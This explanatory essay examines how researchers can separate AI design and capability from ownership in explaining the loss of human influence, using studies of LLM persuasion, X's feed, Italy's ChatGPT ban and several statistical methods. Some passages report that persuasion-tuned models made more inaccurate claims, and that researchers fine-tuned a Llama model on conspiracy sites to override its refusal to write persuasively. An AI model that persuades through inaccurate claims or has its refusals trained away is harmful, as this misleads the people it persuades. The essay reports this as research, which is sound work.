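Choosing replies with a reward model helped the Llama models about as much as an 18-fold increase in training compute would have. The two versions of GPT-4o have the same owner and, as far as outsiders can estimate, the same size, but the gain from one to the other matches what the study's overall trend predicts from about 160 times the compute. A researcher who used training compute to measure design would miss this difference.

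The experiments show that design can change people's opinions while the controller stays the same. They do not show that being persuaded always means losing influence, since people can change their minds for good reasons. Whether the reasons are good depends partly on whether the claims are accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one, and the reward model also lowered accuracy slightly. In the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated would persuade best, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

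The effect of an instruction can also depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave models from four companies the same instruction to argue with information. Across two issues, the instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect on support from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, while the other three models in that experiment became slightly more persuasive. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and xAI's Grok was the least. Because these models differ in both owner and system, the ranking cannot show how much of the difference comes from the owners' choices.

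In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were 4.1 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. A follow-up experiment changed only how fast the AI could argue, by making it write messages of about 55 words instead of 294 and wait about 92 seconds before each one. The AI's advantage disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

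A capability index would probably miss this design effect, because a version of a model that replies slowly and briefly could still know as much and reason as well. The effect also suggests that a rule limiting how much text a political chatbot may send could reduce its persuasive advantage under any owner who obeyed it.

### Small models that match large ones

The reward model raised the small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI is thought to have trained with about 50 times as much compute. Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

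If so, owning the largest models gives a company a smaller advantage in persuasion than one might expect. Spreading control of them would not necessarily protect people either, because many more organisations could then run equally persuasive systems. The finding supports the design-driven account for this one route to losing influence.

However, the small model still relied on OpenAI, because the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had trained that version through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations, so anyone copying the method exactly would need OpenAI's permission. A campaign could train an open reward model instead, but the experiment did not test how well that would work.

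In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model directly, without using a closed model to select its replies. The model had refused to write persuasively, so the researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Their 835 American participants read texts on ten political issues. Fine-tuning the model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy training alone. Further training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing.

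Fine-tuning helped more in the American study than in the British experiments, where it barely helped. The American participants read finished texts instead of holding conversations, and the models had different prior training, so either difference could explain the gap. The American study is also much smaller, and its finding that GPT-4 persuaded no better than a neutral text fits poorly with the larger experiments. Both studies support the narrower conclusion that later training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

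Suppliers could still have power over persuasion even if everyone had equal access to their models. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. Two rival campaigns might pay the same price for the same model, and only one might get its full help. This power depends on the lack of a good substitute. If a small open model does persuade as well, the disfavoured campaign can use that instead.

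### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Researchers can also compare two versions of a social media feed under the same owner. In 2023, users of X could choose an algorithmic feed, which adds and reorders posts, or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, and Elon Musk owned the company throughout.

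Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other party did not change. Turning the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect on their opinions.

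The accounts that people follow probably explain much of this asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. People who already used the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to after researchers turned it off. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, so differences between the people may explain part of the result.

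This asymmetry matters for any study that removes a system to measure its effects. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched users to chronological feeds and found no effect on their political attitudes. The X results show that such a finding does not prove an algorithm harmless, since the algorithm may have changed users' attitudes before the study began.

Musk owned X for both groups, so his ownership cannot explain why they differed, though it may explain why the effect was conservative. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. The experiment measures the effect of X's algorithm as X ran it in 2023. That effect could have been smaller, or gone in the other direction, under an owner with different preferences.

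### Agitating posts and Musk's attention

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington looked for account features associated with greater reach in Twitter's algorithmic feed. Their data came from February 2023, about four months after Musk bought Twitter, and included each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds recorded at the same time. Most of their analysis used a politically balanced group of 376 people.

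Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. The algorithm also showed right-leaning accounts to more people and left-leaning accounts to fewer. The researchers then compared 2,667 accounts, adjusting for political leaning, verification status, number of followers, type of posts and contact with Musk.

Accounts that posted more agitating content gained reach. So did accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted, which appeared in the algorithmic feeds of about 1.5 more of the 376 people than similar accounts did. Once the analysis included these factors, leaning right was no longer associated with a gain in reach, but leaning left was still associated with a loss.

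The link with agitating content looks more like an effect of design. Angry posts attract replies, and an algorithm that rewards replies will spread them whoever owns the platform. Some evidence for this predates the sale. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an experiment on about 2 million users, run by Twitter staff and outside academics, which found that the algorithm already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. But an owner can decide to stop rewarding anger, so the effect comes from design only if most owners would keep rewarding it.

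Musk's attention is harder to classify. He was the most followed person in the sample, and a reply from any such celebrity might increase an account's reach. Alternatively, the company might have adjusted the algorithm to favour its owner. Musk may also have replied to accounts because the algorithm was already showing them to him. It would help to compare the effect of his replies with that of other very popular users' replies, both before and after he bought the company. If his replies increased reach much more after the sale while other celebrities' did not, ownership would be the likelier cause.

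Political side may still have mattered. Musk had interacted with about 17% of the right-leaning accounts and 4% of the left-leaning ones. If he chose accounts partly for their politics, his attention is a mediator, and controlling for it excludes from the estimate one way that leaning right increased an account's reach. The study describes which accounts gained but does not establish why.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

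Researchers can also study what happens when people lose access to a system while the system and its owner stay the same. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service in late April after responding to them. Two teams used public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, to study how the loss affected programmers.

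An early draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, compared with developers in Austria and France, and then recovered. But the 50% drop was only in the chance of publishing a new software release, among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their output did not clearly change.

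The same researchers replaced the draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The new version covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares the last four working days before the ban with the first four after it. It finds no clear overall effect on output. Developers closed about a third fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two days after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing beginners down.

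*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners' productivity gained the most from access, the opposite of what the shorter study implies.

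Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short because software projects go through cycles of design, writing and testing. The four days after the ban also came just before Easter, although Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern before Easter a year earlier. Over a longer period, however, unrelated events in Italy have more time to affect the result. The 6.4% figure is the better estimate of how much developers lost in a month without ChatGPT, but it comes from a single ban in one country.

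Many people found ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose suddenly in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available. Workarounds make the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it is. If losing ChatGPT reduced a developer's output by 9%, but a third of the developers who used it kept access through a VPN, the average output of that whole group would fall by only 6%.

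The Italian case is also an imperfect test of design, because blocking ChatGPT removed both the system and whatever influence OpenAI had over its Italian users. An access shock therefore measures the combined effect of the system and its owner.

The Italian results are more useful for studying dependence. A supplier's threat to withhold its AI, which Carvalho warns about, is only as strong as the harm withholding it would do. In 2023 that harm seems to have been modest, partly because developers had other tools. Firms have since given AI much more of their work, so the results are a poor guide to how strong the same threat would be today.

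### Outages, paid abstention and staggered launches

Outages could show how dependence has changed, because they happen often and cut off access without a government deciding to. ICT Business's *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts about 315,000 problems with Claude that users reported on the tracking site Downdetector in the first quarter of 2026. Users reported about 68,000 problems with ChatGPT on 2 December 2025 alone.

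However, outages don't happen at random. Problems with Claude clustered around surges in demand and new model releases. If people work hardest on the days when a service fails, a simple comparison with ordinary days would understate the harm from the outage. Researchers could compare outage days with equally busy days, or use only failures unrelated to demand or model releases, such as those caused by power cuts. Most outages are also too short to affect negotiations or votes.

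Random assignment avoids the problem of timing. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment on 625 American ChatGPT users who agreed to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with other people, although most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Participants had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded many people whose jobs depend on AI. The experiment also took away every company's AI at once, so its results reflect the effects of AI in general more than those of one owner's system.

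A *staggered launch*, in which a company releases the same model in some places before others, comes closer to the ideal. The owner stays the same, and people gain access on different dates. But the company may launch first where it expects the most customers, and the comparison can fail even if the company chooses the order at random.

Suppose a model launches in France in January and in Spain in July, and people's loss of influence grows by one point for every month they have it. From July through December, the loss grows from 0 to 6 points in Spain and from 6 to 12 in France. Both increase by 6 points, so a study that used France as the comparison group would find no effect. The researcher should instead compare the two countries before July, when Spain doesn't yet have the model. Bonabi and colleagues preferred a sudden ban to gradual adoption partly because early adopters have had longer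 to feel a technology's effects.

### From individuals to a whole society

Even a perfect comparison of systems under one owner reflects that owner's choices, such as how OpenAI retrained GPT-4o or what X's algorithm rewards. A study of a single company therefore cannot show how much of the measured effect would remain under a different owner. Researchers who retrain an open model can at least vary its size and its training separately, which companies rarely do when they launch a new product.

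Effects on individuals can also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A lasting two-point shift in every voter could decide a close election, but rival campaigns with equally good AI might cancel out each other's effects. The experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or only renew it.

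Adding up AI's effects on individual workers can give a wrong prediction for the labour market. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records. Workers reported that chatbots made them more productive, and most employers in the affected occupations had encouraged their use. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, however, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. A wage prediction based on the time individual workers saved would have been wrong, at least over those two years.

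The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An experiment that takes ChatGPT away from randomly chosen workers cannot detect the loss of influence that the design-driven account predicts, because their employers can still use AI to replace them. The loss affects workers with and without ChatGPT equally, so it cancels out when the researcher compares the two groups.

A better experiment would change the system for whole employers. A supplier could give a more capable model to a random half of its business customers a year before the rest, on the same terms, and researchers could compare the pay deals that employees negotiated. If the two halves hired from the same towns, this comparison would miss part of the effect, because workers at a firm still waiting for the new model would bargain less confidently if a nearby firm had already stopped hiring. Randomising by town would therefore be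 better.

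## Checking whether a study has separated the two

Few researchers can run experiments on whole towns, so most evidence will come from observing what happened as AI spread. Suppose such a study finds that open models spread but people's influence did not recover, and concludes that ownership is not the cause. That conclusion could be wrong even if both observations are true. A reader should first check whether control of AI spread along with the models, since it may have stayed concentrated.

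### Where control spread

Control has spread most clearly among the developers of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that developers outside the 20 largest increased their share of the open-model market from 20% to more than 50%, while Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their dominance.

Use of these models is much less evenly spread. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices in research papers that used a single model family. Li and colleagues published request data in which two DeepSeek entries received 57% of the requests. They report a Herfindahl index of about 2,020 on the 10,000-point scale, counting the two entries separately. Combining them under one developer raises the index to at least 3,640.

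Other companies can host DeepSeek's weights, so DeepSeek's share is a better guide to how many users its training choices reach than to its power to withhold AI.

Running a model at home does not remove every dependence either. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined 7,681 accepted changes to the code of llama.cpp, a free program that runs open-weight models on people's own computers and underlies many other tools. Independent contributors made about 65% of the changes in the project's first months but only about 30% by 2026, as chip makers, model developers and the core team took over more of the work. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Because the code is open, others could copy it and continue without Hugging Face, so this is a weaker form of control than owning a data centre.

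Chip ownership became more concentrated over much of the same period, according to Epoch AI's figures for the hyperscalers, so overall concentration may have fallen very little. Suppose it fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each full unit of concentration reduces people's influence by 30 points. The expected recovery would then be only 1.5 points, which few studies could detect. Finding no recovery would not show that ownership was harmless, because control had barely changed.

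### Other changes in the same months

The next check is whether something else changed while open models were spreading. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. On Vercel's service, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. The suspension may have added to this rise but cannot have started it, because DeepSeek was already growing quickly in May.

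The users also changed when Fable 5 returned. Its daily volume on Vercel's service went back almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. A study of total use alone would not have shown this.

Better models are a more serious problem for the claim. In July, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's service came from models that were not available there six months earlier. If wider control raised people's influence by 5 points while more capable systems lowered it by 5, their influence would not change, even though ownership mattered. The study needs a comparison group that received equally capable new systems but had less access to open ones.

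### Placebo tests

A *placebo test* repeats an analysis in a setting where the supposed cause should have no effect. If an effect appears anyway, something else is probably responsible. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe) classifies these tests by whether the researcher replaces the outcome, the cause or the population.

One of their examples is a study of Ukraine's 2014 election, which found that areas with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties. These areas might have supported Russia anyway. One test of this replaced the cause with reception of Russian sports channels, which was not associated with pro-Russian voting. Another replaced the population with people who had satellite television and did not rely on the signal. Among them, news reception was not associated with pro-Russian voting either. The TikTok study replaced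 the outcome when it used recipe posts to distinguish censorship from an outage.

A researcher could test the claim about open models by looking at roofers, whose work AI has changed very little. If roofers' pay deals worsened while open models were spreading, a general downturn might have hidden a recovery among office workers. The test assumes that open models do not affect roofers, which would be wrong if many displaced office workers took up roofing. It also assumes that a downturn would affect both groups, so a rise in interest rates that stopped only construction would wrongly suggest a general downturn.

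Passing a placebo test is weak evidence that a study is sound if the test was unlikely to detect a flaw. Suppose the odds that a study is sound are even before the test, and the test wrongly fails 5% of sound studies. If it detects 80% of flawed studies, a pass raises the odds to nearly 5 to 1 (0.95 / 0.20). If it detects only 10%, a pass raises them to about 1.06 to 1 (0.95 / 0.90).

Researchers can also misread a result that is not statistically significant. Suppose office workers gained 5 points of influence and roofers gained 3, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the study has not shown that office workers gained more influence than roofers.

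Placebo tests can also show that a study understates its margin of error. One study argued that beach counties in New Jersey voted against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 because of shark attacks, and put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 1%. According to Eggers and colleagues, Fowler and Hall repeated the comparison for 593 combinations of state and year without shark attacks. They found a significant difference in 27% of them, when chance alone would produce 5%, because votes in coastal counties often move together for other reasons.

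Outcomes in industries that buy from the same AI suppliers may also be correlated. Treating these industries as independent could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that their data rule out a recovery.

Researchers have an incentive to report only the placebo tests that their study passes. Eggers and colleagues recommend registering the tests before seeing the results.

### Whether the period was long enough

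Influence can take much longer to recover than a model takes to download. Suppose unions renegotiate pay every three years, with renewal dates spread evenly. Six months after open models arrive, only a sixth of the agreements will have been renewed. If each new agreement restores 6 points of influence, the average recovery across all the unions is 1 point.

The spread of open models may not be finished. Most of the shift away from the leading US labs' closed models came in the six months after January 2026, when a16z said that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%. A study that ended in 2025 would have missed most of that shift.

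A study should also report which recoveries it can rule out. An estimated recovery of 1 point with a standard error of 2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 5. The claim that influence "did not recover" is justified only if the upper end of the interval is below the smallest recovery that matters.

### Who supplied the data

The companies that sell access to AI also supply much of the data on its use. Vercel and OpenRouter benefit when customers use many different models, and their customers switch easily, so their data probably overstate how widespread open models are in the whole economy. This makes the change in ownership look larger than it was. Because influence then seems not to have responded to a large change in ownership, the claim that influence comes from capability rather than concentrated ownership looks stronger than it is.

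Outsiders often cannot check the figures. Li and colleagues published request volumes only relative to the most popular model, and their concentration figures leave out some of the private data. On ownership, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its computing capacity over time. A study of people's influence over AI companies should therefore use at least one outcome that those companies do not measure, such as pay agreements or votes.

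### Sensitivity analysis

These checks look for problems that somebody has already thought of. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) points out that even a study that passes its placebo tests may have missed an important factor. It gives a method for calculating how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn the result.

Suppose a study finds that concentrated ownership reduces people's influence, with a *t-value* of 3. This means that the estimate is three times its standard error, which researchers usually consider strong evidence. The study has 100 *degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of quantities it estimates. The first step combines the two numbers:

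*f* = *t* / √(degrees of freedom) = 3 / √100 = 0.3

Now let *D* be the share of the remaining variation in ownership that an unmeasured factor explains, after the study's controls. Let *Y* be the share of the remaining variation in influence that it explains, after the controls and ownership. The factor is strong enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero when:

*Y* × *D* / (1 − *D*) = *f*² = 0.09

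The *robustness value* is the solution when *D* and *Y* are equal. Calling both of them *R* gives:

*R*² / (1 − *R*) = 0.09

*R*² + 0.09*R* − 0.09 = 0

*R* = (√(0.09² + 4 × 0.09) − 0.09) / 2 ≈ 0.26

An unmeasured factor that explained 26% of the remaining variation in both ownership and influence could therefore remove the whole effect. One that explained about 10% of each could still make the result statistically insignificant, according to a formula in *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's guide to their software.

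A robustness value of 26% is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes that the factor is equally related to ownership and influence, and capability may be much more closely related to ownership than to influence. The table shows how much of the remaining variation in influence a factor must explain as its relationship with ownership strengthens.

| Share of ownership explained (*D*) | Share of influence needed to remove the effect (*Y*) |
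|---|---|
| 8.3% | 100% |
| 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.09% |

At a correlation of 0.95, capability explains about 90% of the variation in ownership. With *D* at 0.9, the calculation is:

*Y* = 0.09 × (1 − 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.01

If the study left out capability, capability would have to explain only 1% of the remaining variation in influence to remove the ownership effect. Because capability and ownership are so closely related, a t-value of 3 for ownership does little to rule out capability as the explanation.

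The same calculation applies to a study that finds no effect, as in the claim about open models. A factor strong enough to erase an effect of three standard errors could also hide an effect of that size if it worked in the opposite direction. Capability could have hidden such an effect, because it rose as open models spread. *On the minimum strength of (unobserved) covariates to overturn an insignificant result* (2024) addresses this use of sensitivity analysis.

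The calculation does not show whether such a factor exists. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the hypothetical factor with factors the study measured. Their example is a study of how being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur affected attitudes towards peace. The attackers bombed indiscriminately but targeted women for sexual violence, so a researcher could argue that no unmeasured factor predicted who was harmed within a village as well as gender did, and then calculate how much an equally strong factor could bias the result.

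This is harder with AI, because capability is probably among the strongest predictors of ownership. Comparing capability with a weaker factor, such as how digital an industry is, would make the result look more secure than it is. Researchers must also decide what "equally strong" means. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that different definitions lead to different robustness checks.

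When a study surveys individual workers but ownership varies only between industries, a factor that also varies only between industries cannot explain why two workers in the same industry differ. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows that ignoring this makes the result look more fragile than it is. In a study of how rising sea levels affect Americans' views on climate policy, only 32% of the remaining variation in views was between counties. Correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

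### Bounds for the empty cells

A study with no cases of capable AI under wide ownership may have no sound estimate on which to run a sensitivity analysis. It can still report *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that the data and stated assumptions allow.

In the four-cell example, only the losses of 10 (both factors low) and 50 (both high) are known. The effect of capability when ownership is wide equals the unknown loss under high capability and wide ownership, minus 10. Any assumption about that unknown loss therefore limits the possible size of the effect.

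| Assumption | Possible loss in the missing case | Possible effect of capability |
|---|---|---|
| None, except that losses run from 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | −10 to 90 |
| Higher capability cannot reduce the loss | 10 to 100 | 0 to 90 |
| Greater concentration cannot reduce it either | 10 to 50 | 0 to 40 |

If neither factor can reduce the loss, capability alone might explain anywhere from 0 to 40 points of the 40-point increase. The same range applies to the effect of concentrated ownership when capability is low. Assuming that the two effects add together would require them to total 40 points, but would not narrow either range.

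*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range, as the table does, so that readers can reject the ones they doubt. Both assumptions here could be wrong. Capable AI might help workers negotiate, and concentration might reduce the loss if many companies, as in Davidson's imagined market, could not agree to stop a harmful trend. For a reader who accepts only the first assumption, the range is 0 to 90.

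The claim about open models reports no recovery after an open-weight release. If the release spreads control only partly, that finding does not narrow the bounds on capability's effect. Suppose capability stays the same and the loss falls from 50 to 35. If greater concentration cannot reduce the loss, fully wide ownership would leave a loss of no more than 35, and the possible effect of capability would narrow from 0–40 to 0–25. If the loss instead stays at 50, as the claim reports, the range remains 0–40.

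Real studies must also allow for chance errors in their data. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) had a similar problem when estimating how well a new policy would match reviewers to papers, because some of the matches had never occurred. It filled in the lowest and highest possible scores for the missing cases, then widened the resulting range at both ends to allow for sampling error.

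### Stronger studies and their obstacles

A stronger study would give many towns the same open-weight model and randomly assign who controls it in each town. A company would set the system prompt, filters and terms of use in half the towns, and a board elected by residents would set them in the rest. Later differences between the two groups in residents' ability to change local decisions would then come from who controlled the model.

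The main obstacle is the number of towns needed. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 towns in each group, and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 400. Some boards might also retrain the model or choose a worse host. The results should still count as effects of control, but capability would no longer be equal between the groups. Testing a frontier model this way would require its owner to give up control of it.

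Researchers could use larger public compute awards to test whether independent teams can build capable systems and whether people keep more influence when those teams do. A formula like XSEDE's could make the size of each award close to random, but XSEDE's cuts would be too small for this test. In the British persuasion experiments, ten times the training compute added 1.6 points to a model's effect. At that rate, cutting compute by 30% would change the effect by only about a quarter of a point. A programme would have to give some teams ten times as much compute as others, which would be hard to defend to the teams that received less.

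It would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that one million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. That much compute is about 90 times the size of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. Even then, dozens of teams would be a small sample, and some would lack the staff to use their awards well.

Companies could help much more easily by announcing staggered releases in advance. Researchers would then have time to measure influence before the releases and register their placebo tests. But customers who know the date may renegotiate early, and a company may refuse to commit to a schedule while its rivals are free to respond. Staggering also works poorly for open weights, since the first group to receive them can pass them on to everyone else. A company could instead stagger permission to use the weights commercially, if it could enforce the licence.

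Outside access to usage data would improve nearly every study, but companies have good reasons to protect private conversations and weaker reasons to hide unflattering results. An independent body could run the same analysis inside each company, using rating scales like those that Sharma and colleagues released, and publish only totals. Several companies would have to take part and start before the next major release, since they may delete the earlier conversations that researchers need for comparison.
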